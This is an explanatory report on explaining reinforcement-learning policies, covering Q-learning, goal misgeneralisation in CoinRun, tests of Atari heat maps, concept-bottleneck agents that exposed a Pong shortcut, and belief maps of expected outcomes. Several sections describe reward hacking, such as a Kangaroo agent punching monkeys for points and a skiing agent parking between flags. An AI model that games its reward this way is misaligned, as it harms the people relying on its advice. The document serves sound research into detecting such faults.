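# Explaining an agent's intentions: can users tell when a reinforcement-learning policy may be harmful?

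## How a learned policy gives advice, and why its user may not see that the advice is harmful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent starts in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state, repeating this until the task ends. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase total reward. The method became famous through board games and video games, and developers are now bringing it into healthcare and automated vehicles, where a bad action can injure someone.

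### Rewards, Q-values and a small grid

A grid of 25 squares is enough to show the arithmetic. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching program in which an agent starts in one corner and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering either of two pits, and −0.1 for every ordinary move. The state is the square the agent stands on, and the actions are the four directions.

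The program multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.95 for every move of delay, so later rewards count for less. The 10 points at the end of the shortest route, which is eight moves long, add only about 6.98 to the value of the starting square. Subtracting the discounted penalties for the first seven moves leaves 6.38.

A Q-value is the total discounted reward an agent expects if it takes a given action now and then follows its policy. If the agent is three moves from the goal and next to a pit, moving towards the goal has a Q-value of −0.1 − 0.095 + 9.025 = 8.83, and moving into the pit has a Q-value of −10. An agent that has learned both values chooses the action with the larger one.

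At the start it knows neither. The program fills a table of 100 entries (25 squares, four moves each) with zeros and corrects one entry after every move:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\right)$$

Here *s* is the old state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *s′* the new state, *b* any action available in *s′*, γ the discount factor, and α the learning rate, which sets how much one experience changes the entry. With α at 0.3, the first time the agent reaches the goal, the entry for its last move rises from 0 to 3. The next time it steps onto the square just before the goal, the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.3 × (−0.1 + 0.95 × 3), or about 0.83, and in this way value spreads backwards from the goal one square at a time.

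A Q-value reduces a forecast to one number, which loses information. On the square with the pit beside it, two moves both have the value 8.83 because two routes to the goal are equally short. A user cannot tell from that number which route the agent will take.

A table needs a row for every state, and no table could hold every possible camera image or patient record. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and computes the Q-values, or the policy itself. The network produces an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. But people can't read it the way they can read Jueng's 100 entries. The maze-running agents trained in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) have 4.8 million parameters each, none of which belongs to a particular state. *A Survey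 on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) judges deep reinforcement learning unready for driving or medicine because of this opacity and its tendency to overfit the training environment.

### Acting and advising

A game-playing agent carries out the moves it chooses, but in a hospital the same policy might only recommend a dose and leave the decision to a doctor. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, singles out critical decisions like this, which involve both human and machine, as a reason to want explanations. Huber (2024), in a doctoral thesis on agents that work from images, adds that users have to know when to rely on the agent and when not to.

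Advice is harmful when the recommended action would injure someone or take away a safe way out, whatever reward the agent expects from it. Being able to refuse advice helps only people who can tell good advice from bad. Others may reject everything unfamiliar and lose the benefit of the system, or accept everything, which amounts to letting the agent act. The agent's forecast of future reward, the Q-value, also assumes that its own policy makes every later choice, so a doctor who takes the first recommendation and then departs from the plan can no longer rely on that forecast.

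### Four ways to score well and do harm

**The reward can leave out harm.** Suppose a policy is rewarded for bringing a patient's blood pressure into the normal range but not penalized for damage the drug does along the way. It can get the maximum reward and still hurt the patient. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking or specification gaming. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal definition, in which a proxy reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, it gives a higher score to the one that is worse by the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from loopholes in the environment, such as a simulator bug that lets the agent skip the task, but notes that the boundary is unclear.

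An agent's behaviour alone does not identify the fault. When Jueng's students change the pit's reward to +5, the agent dives into pits because it has explored too little, although the behaviour suggests a broken reward. From the starting square, a pit is then worth about 4.0 and the goal still 6.38. At +20 the pit is worth about 16.9, and diving in is the best policy for the reward as written. Jueng could tell the cases apart because the best policy can be computed for a grid this small. Where it can't be, as in a hospital ward, the next best thing is to log the real measures of success separately from the training reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends.

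**The agent learned a different goal.** In this case the reward is correct, but the policy pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at ICML 2022) gives the standard example. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it ran past the coin and finished at the right-hand end.

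Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Their formal test compares how well a goal-seeking agent and a fixed mechanical routine explain the observed behaviour. If the goal-seeking agent explains it better and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised. The test worked well in a small grid, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-seeking, against 0.07 for one that had memorised its moves. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

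An average score can make a faulty agent look partly successful. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.50%. An agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) produced agents that could handle coins anywhere after training with coins spread over just the rightmost 20% of each level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, considers training in which a small share of levels distinguishes the true goal from the stand-in. If the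 best possible score on any level is 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can therefore end with that policy. In the paper's maze experiments, the share needed under ordinary training was about 10% in two environments and 1% in a third, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun is not always enough.

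Guessing which wrong goal a policy has picked up is harder still. Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. A simple ranking of objects correctly predicted 89.73% of their choices. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a later stage had trained the agent on something else. The agents usually favoured shape over colour. Yet when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it favoured colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. Both teams used image-processing networks in mazes, and Brown and Young tested only one architecture, with one training run per agent, so these results don't establish that either preference would hold in a new system.

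**The situation was absent from training.** An agent can also lack the skill for a new state and have no coherent goal there. Even Jueng's table shows a mild form of this. After 50,000 practice runs, its preferred move was right in 98.5% of squares on average, and the errors were in squares far from the start, which the agent rarely visited. The problem is harder to see with a neural network, because its output looks the same for unfamiliar and familiar inputs, so a doctor sees a recommended dose in both cases.

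A medical policy has to learn from records of what doctors did, because an untrained agent cannot safely experiment on patients. The records contain no outcome for a dose that no doctor gave, so the network's estimate for that dose is a guess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the typical result, in which the policy chooses an action that the data do not support because the network extrapolated badly and overestimated that action's value. Bad estimates can also make a policy too cautious. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020), a blackjack agent trained on a small fixed set of past hands stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust.

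### Three levels of explanation for one decision

Suppose the coin in a CoinRun level is on a ledge halfway along, and the agent runs right, past the ledge. Why does it do that?

An input-level explanation shows which parts of the input most affected the choice, often as a heat map over the screen. A common method measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Langosco and colleagues applied this method to screens from the end of a level and found that the map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. A viewer could therefore take the map to mean that the agent was seeking either the coin or the wall.

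A concept-level explanation uses terms people already know. For this decision, the explanation might be that the choice depends on the distance to the right-hand end and not on the distance to the coin. Some measurements support this. The researchers compared the network's value estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference.

An intention-level explanation describes the future outcome that an action is meant to bring about. In this case, the explanation would be that the agent will clear the next obstacle, keep running and finish against the right-hand wall without touching the coin. Of the three accounts, this one shows the fault most directly to someone who knows the game is about coins. Yau and colleagues criticise input-level methods in general for showing what drives an action but not what the agent expects it to achieve. They cite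 the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) defines a person's intention as a state of affairs that they aim at and commit to. For a policy, the word means less, usually a forecast of where its actions lead.

Researchers have no agreed way to classify explanations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and classified them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and how they explain it. The input, concept and intention levels do not correspond to these categories.

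An explanation at any level can be convincing and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what produced the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent trained on the game CoinRun had two learned parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated the value of states during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall, so an explanation drawn from the critic would be that the agent was trying to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent carried on through. The actor had learned to move right, so the explanation based on the critic was unfaithful even though it came from inside the same system.

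### Explanation, testing and verification

An explanation describes why a policy took an action and gives a person grounds for a judgement. Testing shows what the policy does in the cases tried. Verification uses a mathematical proof about a system, or a model of it, to determine whether a stated property holds in every case covered.

Explaining a policy can suggest a test that people might not otherwise think of. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a policy in the form of a decision tree small enough to read, in a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. Anyone reading the tree could suspect that the policy had learned this particular layout rather than a general rule for finding the goal. A test confirmed this, as the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved.

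Proofs can give broader guarantees, but only when their premises hold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that minimises its worst shortfall over all the levels an adversary could choose cannot misgeneralise badly on any mixture of those levels. The agents they trained by this method did better than ordinary ones, but still sometimes pursued the wrong goal when levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one were very rare, because training did not always reach the policy the theorem describes. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a particular trained network will generalise well. Shields, which block actions whose computed risk is too high, also depend on proofs with their own premises.

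### The proposal

In his doctoral thesis at the University of Surrey, Herman Yau argues that the decisions of deep reinforcement learning are opaque, which leaves people vulnerable when its advice is harmful. He proposes to uncover an agent's intention by recording, during training, which future states it expects to reach, and to express that intention in concepts people understand.

This protects users only if the recovered intention is faithful and the person reading it notices the harm and acts on it. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other. The four sources of harm also differ in how much an intention could reveal. If a reward ignores a drug's side effects, a forecast of the patient's future states might expose them, provided the state includes the damaged organ. If the data were misleading, an expert might recognise an implausible forecast, as a blackjack player would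 with the agent that expects to go bust. In CoinRun, however, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a record of the outcomes the agent expected would have shown it reaching the coin, as its designers wanted.

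## Breakout and Pong: explanations tested by changing the game

In CoinRun, moving the coin revealed a goal that could not be seen from the agent's behavior in ordinary levels. Researchers can test an explanation in the same way. An explanation of why an agent acts usually implies something about what it would do in a slightly different situation, and in a video game a programmer can create that situation and watch what happens. Much of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. These games have long been the standard benchmark for deep reinforcement learning.

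### Drawing a heat map of a game screen

The heat maps in the CoinRun study came from tiny changes to single pixels. Such changes often produce images that no game would display, and the maps can be hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur a whole patch of the screen instead. They shrink a frame to 80 by 80 grey pixels, blur the area around one point, and measure how much the network's outputs differ between the original and blurred frames. Then they move the patch and repeat. In Pong, blurring the ball removes some information about where it is, and if the outputs change a lot, that part of the map is bright.

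For a patch centred on pixel (*i*, *j*) of the frame at time *t*, the brightness is

$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here *I* is the sequence of frames so far, *I′* is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and π<sub>u</sub> is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network turns into probabilities. Suppose a network scores three moves at 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The differences are 1, −1 and 0, so the brightness at the ball is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes one score by 0.1, the brightness there is 0.005. Squaring the differences removes their signs, so the map shows that the ball affects the scores but not which move it favours.

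Placing a patch at every fifth pixel gives 256 patches per frame, which is enough for a usable map. The agent's actor and critic have separate maps, usually blue for the actor and red for the critic.

Maps like these can catch crude cheating. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with extra pixels along the top edge that encoded an expert player's likely next move, and showed that the maps let non-experts detect agents that were scoring well for the wrong reasons. This was an easy case, since an agent playing normally would have no need to look at the top edge.

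### A Breakout agent and its tunnel

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores by knocking bricks out. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and bounces between the ceiling and the top row, removing many bricks quickly. Trained agents do this too. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's map suddenly brightened at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for 70 frames, which they described as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". A viewer could easily conclude that the agent knows what a tunnel is and tries to dig one.

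Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that conclusion in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, presented at ICLR 2020. They trained their own Breakout agent and found a frame in which the map was bright over a gap in the bricks. They then changed the game with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a program set the position of every object.

If the network responds to tunnels as such, the bright area on the map should follow the gap when the wall is flipped from left to right. Atrey and colleagues flipped the wall alone, and then the wall, ball and paddle together, but the bright pattern did not carry over to the new gap in either case. They also slid the wall sideways in small steps. The tunnel's brightness fell as the wall moved left and rose as it moved right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but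 the tunnels still differed in brightness. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

The result rules out the claim that the agent has learned to aim at any tunnel, but the agent might still aim at tunnels only in the places where it usually digs them. The experiment also compared heat maps and did not establish where the agent would send the ball in the altered game. The original evidence was weak for another reason too: Greydanus and colleagues saw the tunnel highlighted in the critic's map, and the CoinRun agent showed that a critic's values can differ from what drives the actor's moves.

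Flipping the wall changes the game's state, and the game draws the new frame in the usual way. A blurred ball, by contrast, corresponds to no position in the game, and the network may never have learned a sensible response to it. Atrey and colleagues call a change like flipping the wall a semantics-preserving intervention, one that alters the picture but keeps the concept under test. They warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which also change the concept, such as teleporting the player's character.

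### Two hunches about Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. They suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route. Since the game runs the same way each time, a well-trained agent can estimate roughly how far along it is from the score.

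They altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and counting it down from 3,000. They then followed 50 runs of each version for 1,000 time steps. Every alteration changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the displayed score did influence its play. But the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed. The correlations between change in reward and change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The map correctly showed that the agent's play depended on the score, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or about to die.

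The second hunch was that enemies nearer the agent were brighter on the maps, as they should be if the agent watches for danger. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, brightness had a statistically significant link to distance for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, distance had no detectable effect on brightness for any of the five. The agent might still avoid enemies well, but the maps gave no evidence about how.

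### Forty-six claims and three experiments

To find out how often researchers test such readings, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main heat-map methods. In 11 of the papers they found 46 claims about agents that used heat maps as evidence. All 46 treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with further experiments, and for one of those claims the experiment was collecting more heat maps from additional runs.

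Some of the claims could not be tested as worded. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is hard to say what observation would count against "misunderstood". Atrey and colleagues propose a template that forces a claim into testable parts:

> {set of concepts} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

"Salient" here means bright on the heat map. For Breakout, the concepts are the bricks, the representation is a partly finished tunnel, and the behaviour is steering the ball towards it. An experimenter can change or measure each of these. Atrey and colleagues still think heat maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses. In Amidar, for example, without the map few people would have thought to change the score display.

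Most of these experiments used one standard network architecture and two games. They show that the usual way of reading heat maps can fail, but not how often it fails.

### Building the concepts into the policy

A concept bottleneck model first converts its input into quantities that people have named, then decides using only those quantities. Its users therefore don't have to supply the concepts themselves, as they do with a heat map. Researchers first developed these models mainly to classify images. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., NeurIPS 2024) adapts them to agents as Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots.

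A SCoBot playing Pong works in three stages. First, an object extractor lists the position and colour of the ball, the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle (the "enemy") and the two score displays in the frame. Next, a fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between ball and paddle, or the ball's speed. Finally, a decision tree picks an action, such as UP, through a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one quantity with a threshold.

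Decision trees are hard to train with reinforcement learning because a yes-or-no test has no slope for the training algorithm to follow. So Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network on the relations, then used an existing algorithm, VIPER, to build a tree that imitates the network. Across nine Atari games, SCoBots scored roughly as well as deep networks also trained for 20 million frames.

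A reader can follow a single decision down the tree. In Skiing, for example, the agent moves right because the next flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Someone who knows that skiers must pass between the flags can see that this reason makes sense.

### The enemy's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple version of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return the ball. Deep agents trained on it easily beat the built-in opponent. In the study by Delfosse and colleagues, the agents' heat maps were bright over the ball and both paddles, roughly where a person would expect a competent player to look.

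The SCoBot's tree gave a different impression. A poster by Delfosse and colleagues shows one path through it, which compares the vertical distance between ball and paddle with several thresholds and then checks the height of the agent's own paddle. The agent finally moves up because the vertical distance between the two paddles is greater than 8. A person playing Pong has no reason to line up with the opponent.

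The explanation lay in the game's code, which moves the enemy's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Over 100,000 frames of random play, Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the enemy's paddle is the steadier cue. An agent can play very well by using the paddle's position to estimate the ball's.

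Earlier work had come close to identifying this problem, which Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents trained in a home-made Pong did much better against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only part of the time. The paper suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) also noted that Pong's enemy follows the ball, with a correlation of 0.84 over ten random games. The SCoBots work added a policy in which people can see the dependence on the opponent's paddle, and a direct test of that dependence.

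The researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, but it could still return the ball. A person could cope, since the ball and their own paddle remain visible. The table gives the results. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game played to 21, and random play scores about −20.7.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Enemy's paddle invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
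| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot trained without the enemy | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The last row shows an agent with the problem fixed. The enemy is a named item on the SCoBot's list of objects, so a person can remove it before training. The agent trained without it had to use the ball, and it could play both versions. A human player in the same benchmark averages 14.6 in ordinary Pong, so nobody could have told from the ordinary scores that two of these three agents would collapse in the changed game.

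An agent might also fail against an invisible enemy simply because a screen with one paddle is unlike anything it saw in training. A second version of the game answers much of this objection by using a "lazy" enemy, which stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program watches the part of the console's memory that stores the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps overwriting the enemy's height with its previous value. Everything stays visible and looks as it did in training, but the enemy's position no longer indicates the ball's height. TU Darmstadt's web page about this research, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, shows that deep agents also perform worse in this version and choose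 moves that make no sense to a viewer.

The heat map correctly marked the enemy's paddle as important, but viewers wrongly assumed that the agent used it as a person would, to see where the opponent had left a gap. Greydanus and colleagues had found a different pattern in the same game. Their Pong agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Just before that shot, the map was bright over the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. This is plausible, but a map alone cannot confirm it.

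The tree also explains only the SCoBot. A deep network trained on the same game may not have learned the same shortcut, so Delfosse and colleagues needed the altered games to find out. The tree led them to suspect a specific shortcut, and the experiment showed that deep networks had learned it too.

### Repairing a reward, and breaking it again

In Kangaroo, the fault is in the reward itself. The player, a mother kangaroo, is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching the monkeys on the way earns more points in total than climbing. In one situation, the SCoBot's decision tree leads to a punch because a monkey is within 7 pixels. With all concepts available, the agent scored about 2,777 points without completing the level. That is close to the human score of 3,035, so the score alone would have suggested near-human competence.

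Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. After retraining, the agents completed the level every time and scored about 4,050. The repair required knowledge of the layout, because the added code rewards moving left on some platforms and right on others, as well as moving up.

Such repairs can go wrong, as one did in Skiing. The game gives the bonus for passing between flags only at the end of a run, so agents struggle to connect it with their actions. When the researchers added a reward for the skier's position relative to the next two flags, the agent learned to stop between them and stay there, so they had to add a second reward for speed. The final agents scored about −6,500, compared with −23,000 without the extra rewards and −4,300 for a human. The readable concepts made the new reward easy to write, but the researchers discovered its flaw by watching the agent.

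### A tree that is the policy

SCoBots produce a decision tree by copying a neural network, and the tree may behave differently from the network. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured the effect on performance with a simplified form of VIPER. On a standard task of swinging up a pendulum and balancing it, the neural network averaged −191 (closer to zero is better). Trees copied from it averaged −1,251 when limited to five levels of tests and −854 when limited to eight. Such a tree is an unfaithful explanation of the network. If the tree replaces the network as the agent, the explanation is faithful, but the agent performs much worse.

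The SYMPOL method trains the tree directly. When the agent acts, every test in the tree gives a hard yes or no. When the training algorithm works out how to adjust the thresholds, it ignores the step that rounds each test to yes or no, so that it has a slope to follow. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, since it takes no part in choosing actions after training. SYMPOL scored −323 on the pendulum, and its trees averaged about 50 nodes (tests and final actions together) after redundant branches were removed. It does worse than a neural network on some tasks. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it scored −57 while a neural network scored 241.

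The lava grid, where a readable tree showed that an agent had learned one layout, comes from this work and is called DistShift. The tree tests what is on particular squares near the agent. Its rules amount to keeping an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and not stepping into lava. Neither rule is about finding the goal, but together they happen to lead there in this grid.

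Opaque policies trained on the same grid also got stuck when Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava. These policies had the same goal misgeneralisation, but their ordinary scores would not have prompted anyone to run the test. The researchers then retrained the tree in grids with random positions. The new tree had rules for avoiding lava and walls and for recognising the goal and stepping onto it, and the agent solved the randomised grids.

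This is the clearest case here of researchers reading a policy, suspecting a fault, testing for it and fixing it. It is also an easy case, because DistShift was designed to catch this kind of failure, so they knew what to look for. They read the tree themselves and did not test whether an outsider would have noticed the problem.

### What a readable policy needs

People choose the concepts in a SCoBot by writing a list of relations, and the policy can use only what is on it. That helped in Pong, where they could remove the enemy because the agent can win without seeing it, by returning steep shots that the enemy struggles to catch. But removing a cue is safe only when someone knows that the task doesn't need it. In a less well understood task, an expert might remove a quantity that looks irrelevant and make the policy worse, or keep a misleading one because it looks sensible.

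Trees depend on the choice of concepts more than networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the objects' raw properties, the scores of the tree agents fell in six of the nine games, while those of the neural network agents fell in only one. A network can compute a distance by subtracting one position from another, but a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold has to approximate the subtraction with many tests, which also makes the tree harder to read. Delfosse and colleagues also name Ms. Pac-Man as a game that their current list of concepts doesn't cover, because an agent there has to find its way through a maze.

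A second assumption is that the object extractor is accurate. In the main experiments, SCoBots used OCAtari, which reads objects from the console's memory almost perfectly. A vehicle that relies on cameras has no such memory to read. To imitate a flawed detector, the researchers made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors to positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but they tested agents with neural networks, not the trees that people would read. Detection errors also undermine the explanation, because a test labelled "distance to the ball" is misleading if the detector has mistaken something else for the ball.

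Trees can also grow too large to read easily. According to Marton and colleagues, VIPER builds trees of around 1,000 nodes, which suit mathematical checking better than reading. In their comparison, copied trees with up to eight levels averaged 292 nodes. A user can still follow one decision through such a tree, since it involves at most eight tests. Working out what the policy would do in every situation is much harder, but seeing the whole policy is what exposed the wall-following agent.

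Testing an explanation by experiment requires something that researchers can change. With Atari games, they can change the console's memory. Atrey and colleagues point out that editing the input image can sometimes replace control over the game, and that they could have shifted the Breakout bricks this way, though with more work.

### Later tests on simplified games

Blüml and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the SCoBots team, extended the Pong experiment in 2025 with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of over 30 games. Most of the changes make a game easier. One version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, stops all the cars. A version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

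About 130 volunteers, recruited online and not chosen for skill at games, each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and an altered version. They did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games and worse in two, including Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Deep agents trained for 200 million frames mostly did worse on the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, although its average over the wider set of variations stayed above the human level.

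SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, 20%, and colour changes barely affected them or other agents that work from lists of objects. Their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still made them fail. Named concepts gave these agents some protection against superficial changes, but the tree can still combine those concepts in a way that works only in the original game.

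Blüml and colleagues take the drops as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. The case is strong for Pong, because the tree identified a particular cue and the altered game removed it. For many other games, the only evidence is a lower score. An agent that has never seen a stationary car may fail in Freeway because it relied on some accidental pattern in the traffic, or because its network responds erratically to an unfamiliar scene. Distinguishing the two requires a specific explanation of what the agent was using, and then a change to the game that removes only that.

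## Blackjack, cart-pole and taxi: recording what an agent expects to happen

A decision tree for Pong can show that the agent moved up because of the gap between the two paddles, but not what the agent expected the move to lead to. Yau and colleagues tried to add this by storing a forecast of future states while the agent learns. They tested the method on blackjack, a pole-balancing task and a simulated taxi, all much simpler than an Atari game. Here, an agent "expects" an outcome when a learned table or network gives that outcome a high number. Expecting is weaker than intending, since a driver can expect to be late without aiming to be.

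### Why a Q-value cannot reveal the route

On one square of Jueng's grid, two moves had the same value, 8.83, because two routes to the goal were equally short. Yau and colleagues proved a theorem based on this kind of tie. Their proof uses a small decision chain in which two routes pass through different states but earn the same reward.

Suppose an agent takes one step to a fork and then goes left or right, and either branch ends the task with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step has a Q-value of 0.9 and each branch has a Q-value of 1. These values are the same for an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right. Any method that works out the expected route from the Q-values must give the same answer for both agents, so it is wrong about at least one. Yau and colleagues conclude that no general method can recover an agent's expected outcomes after training,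 so programmers have to collect this information while the agent learns.

That conclusion is broader than the proof. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yau and colleagues read the theorem as a single counterexample, which rules out a method that always works but not one that often works. The researchers accepted that explanations made after training can sometimes be correct. The proof also covers only Q-values. Anyone who can run the agent at the fork will see which branch it takes, because the program needs some rule for breaking ties. Where there are no ties, someone who has the whole Q-table and knows how the game responds can follow the highest value from state to state. A neural network also contains more than its outputs, and other researchers have looked for plans in its internal activity.

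### Two tables that learn together

The record that Yau and colleagues collect is the belief map, written H. For each state *s* and action *a*, H(*s*, *a*) is a table with one entry for every state and action that could follow. Each entry holds the number of visits the agent expects, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The agent updates H after every move, alongside Q:

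$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}(s',b^*)\right)$$

$$H_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,H_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H_{\text{old}}(s',b^*)\right)$$

The first line is the ordinary Q-learning rule, where *b*\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state *s′*. The second line replaces the reward *r* with **1**<sub>s,a</sub>, a table of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for the state and action just visited, so H adds up visits instead of rewards.

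Suppose an agent follows a two-step route, where the first step earns no reward and the second earns a reward of 2 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, every value starts at zero, and the agent updates each step in the order it visits them.

| After | Q, first step | H, first step to itself | H, first step to second step | Q, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
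| One episode | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Two episodes | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 1.5 |
| Very many episodes | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |

In the first episode, the agent updates the first step before it has learned anything about the second, so the first step's Q-value stays at 0. The first step's map records half a visit to that step, because the learning rate moves each entry halfway to its target. By the end of the episode, the second step has a Q-value of 1, and its map also records half a visit to itself. In the second episode, the first step's Q-value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, and the expected visits from the first step to the second become 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Multiplying those visits by the reward gives 0.225 × 2 = 0.45, which matches the Q-value.

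The match holds in general, and this is the second theorem of Yau and colleagues. If *R* lists the reward for every state and action, then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,u} H(s,a)[x,u]\; R(x,u)$$

at every stage of training. The proof is by induction. Before training, both sides are zero. Now suppose the equation holds for every entry, and the agent makes one more move. The new Q-value mixes the old one with the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next action. The new map mixes the old one, in the same proportions, with a single visit plus the discounted map of the next action. Multiply the new map by the rewards. The old map gives the old Q-value, the single visit gives the reward, and the next action's map gives the next action's Q-value, so the total is the new Q-value, and the equation survives the move.

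For this to work, both tables must start at zero and use the same learning rate, and a given state and action must always earn the same reward. Blackjack breaks the last condition, because a player who stops at 18 sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Yau and colleagues therefore added states for winning, losing, drawing and going bust, so that the reward depends on the state the hand ends in.

The equation relates the map to the Q-values but does not guarantee that the map is accurate. After two episodes, the map predicts 0.225 visits to the second step from the first, although the agent has gone there both times. The equation would not expose a wrong map either, because at the fork, a map that predicts the left branch and one that predicts the right branch both give 0.9 when multiplied by the rewards. The shared update links the map to the agent, since it uses the same experiences and the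 same next action for the map as for the Q-values.

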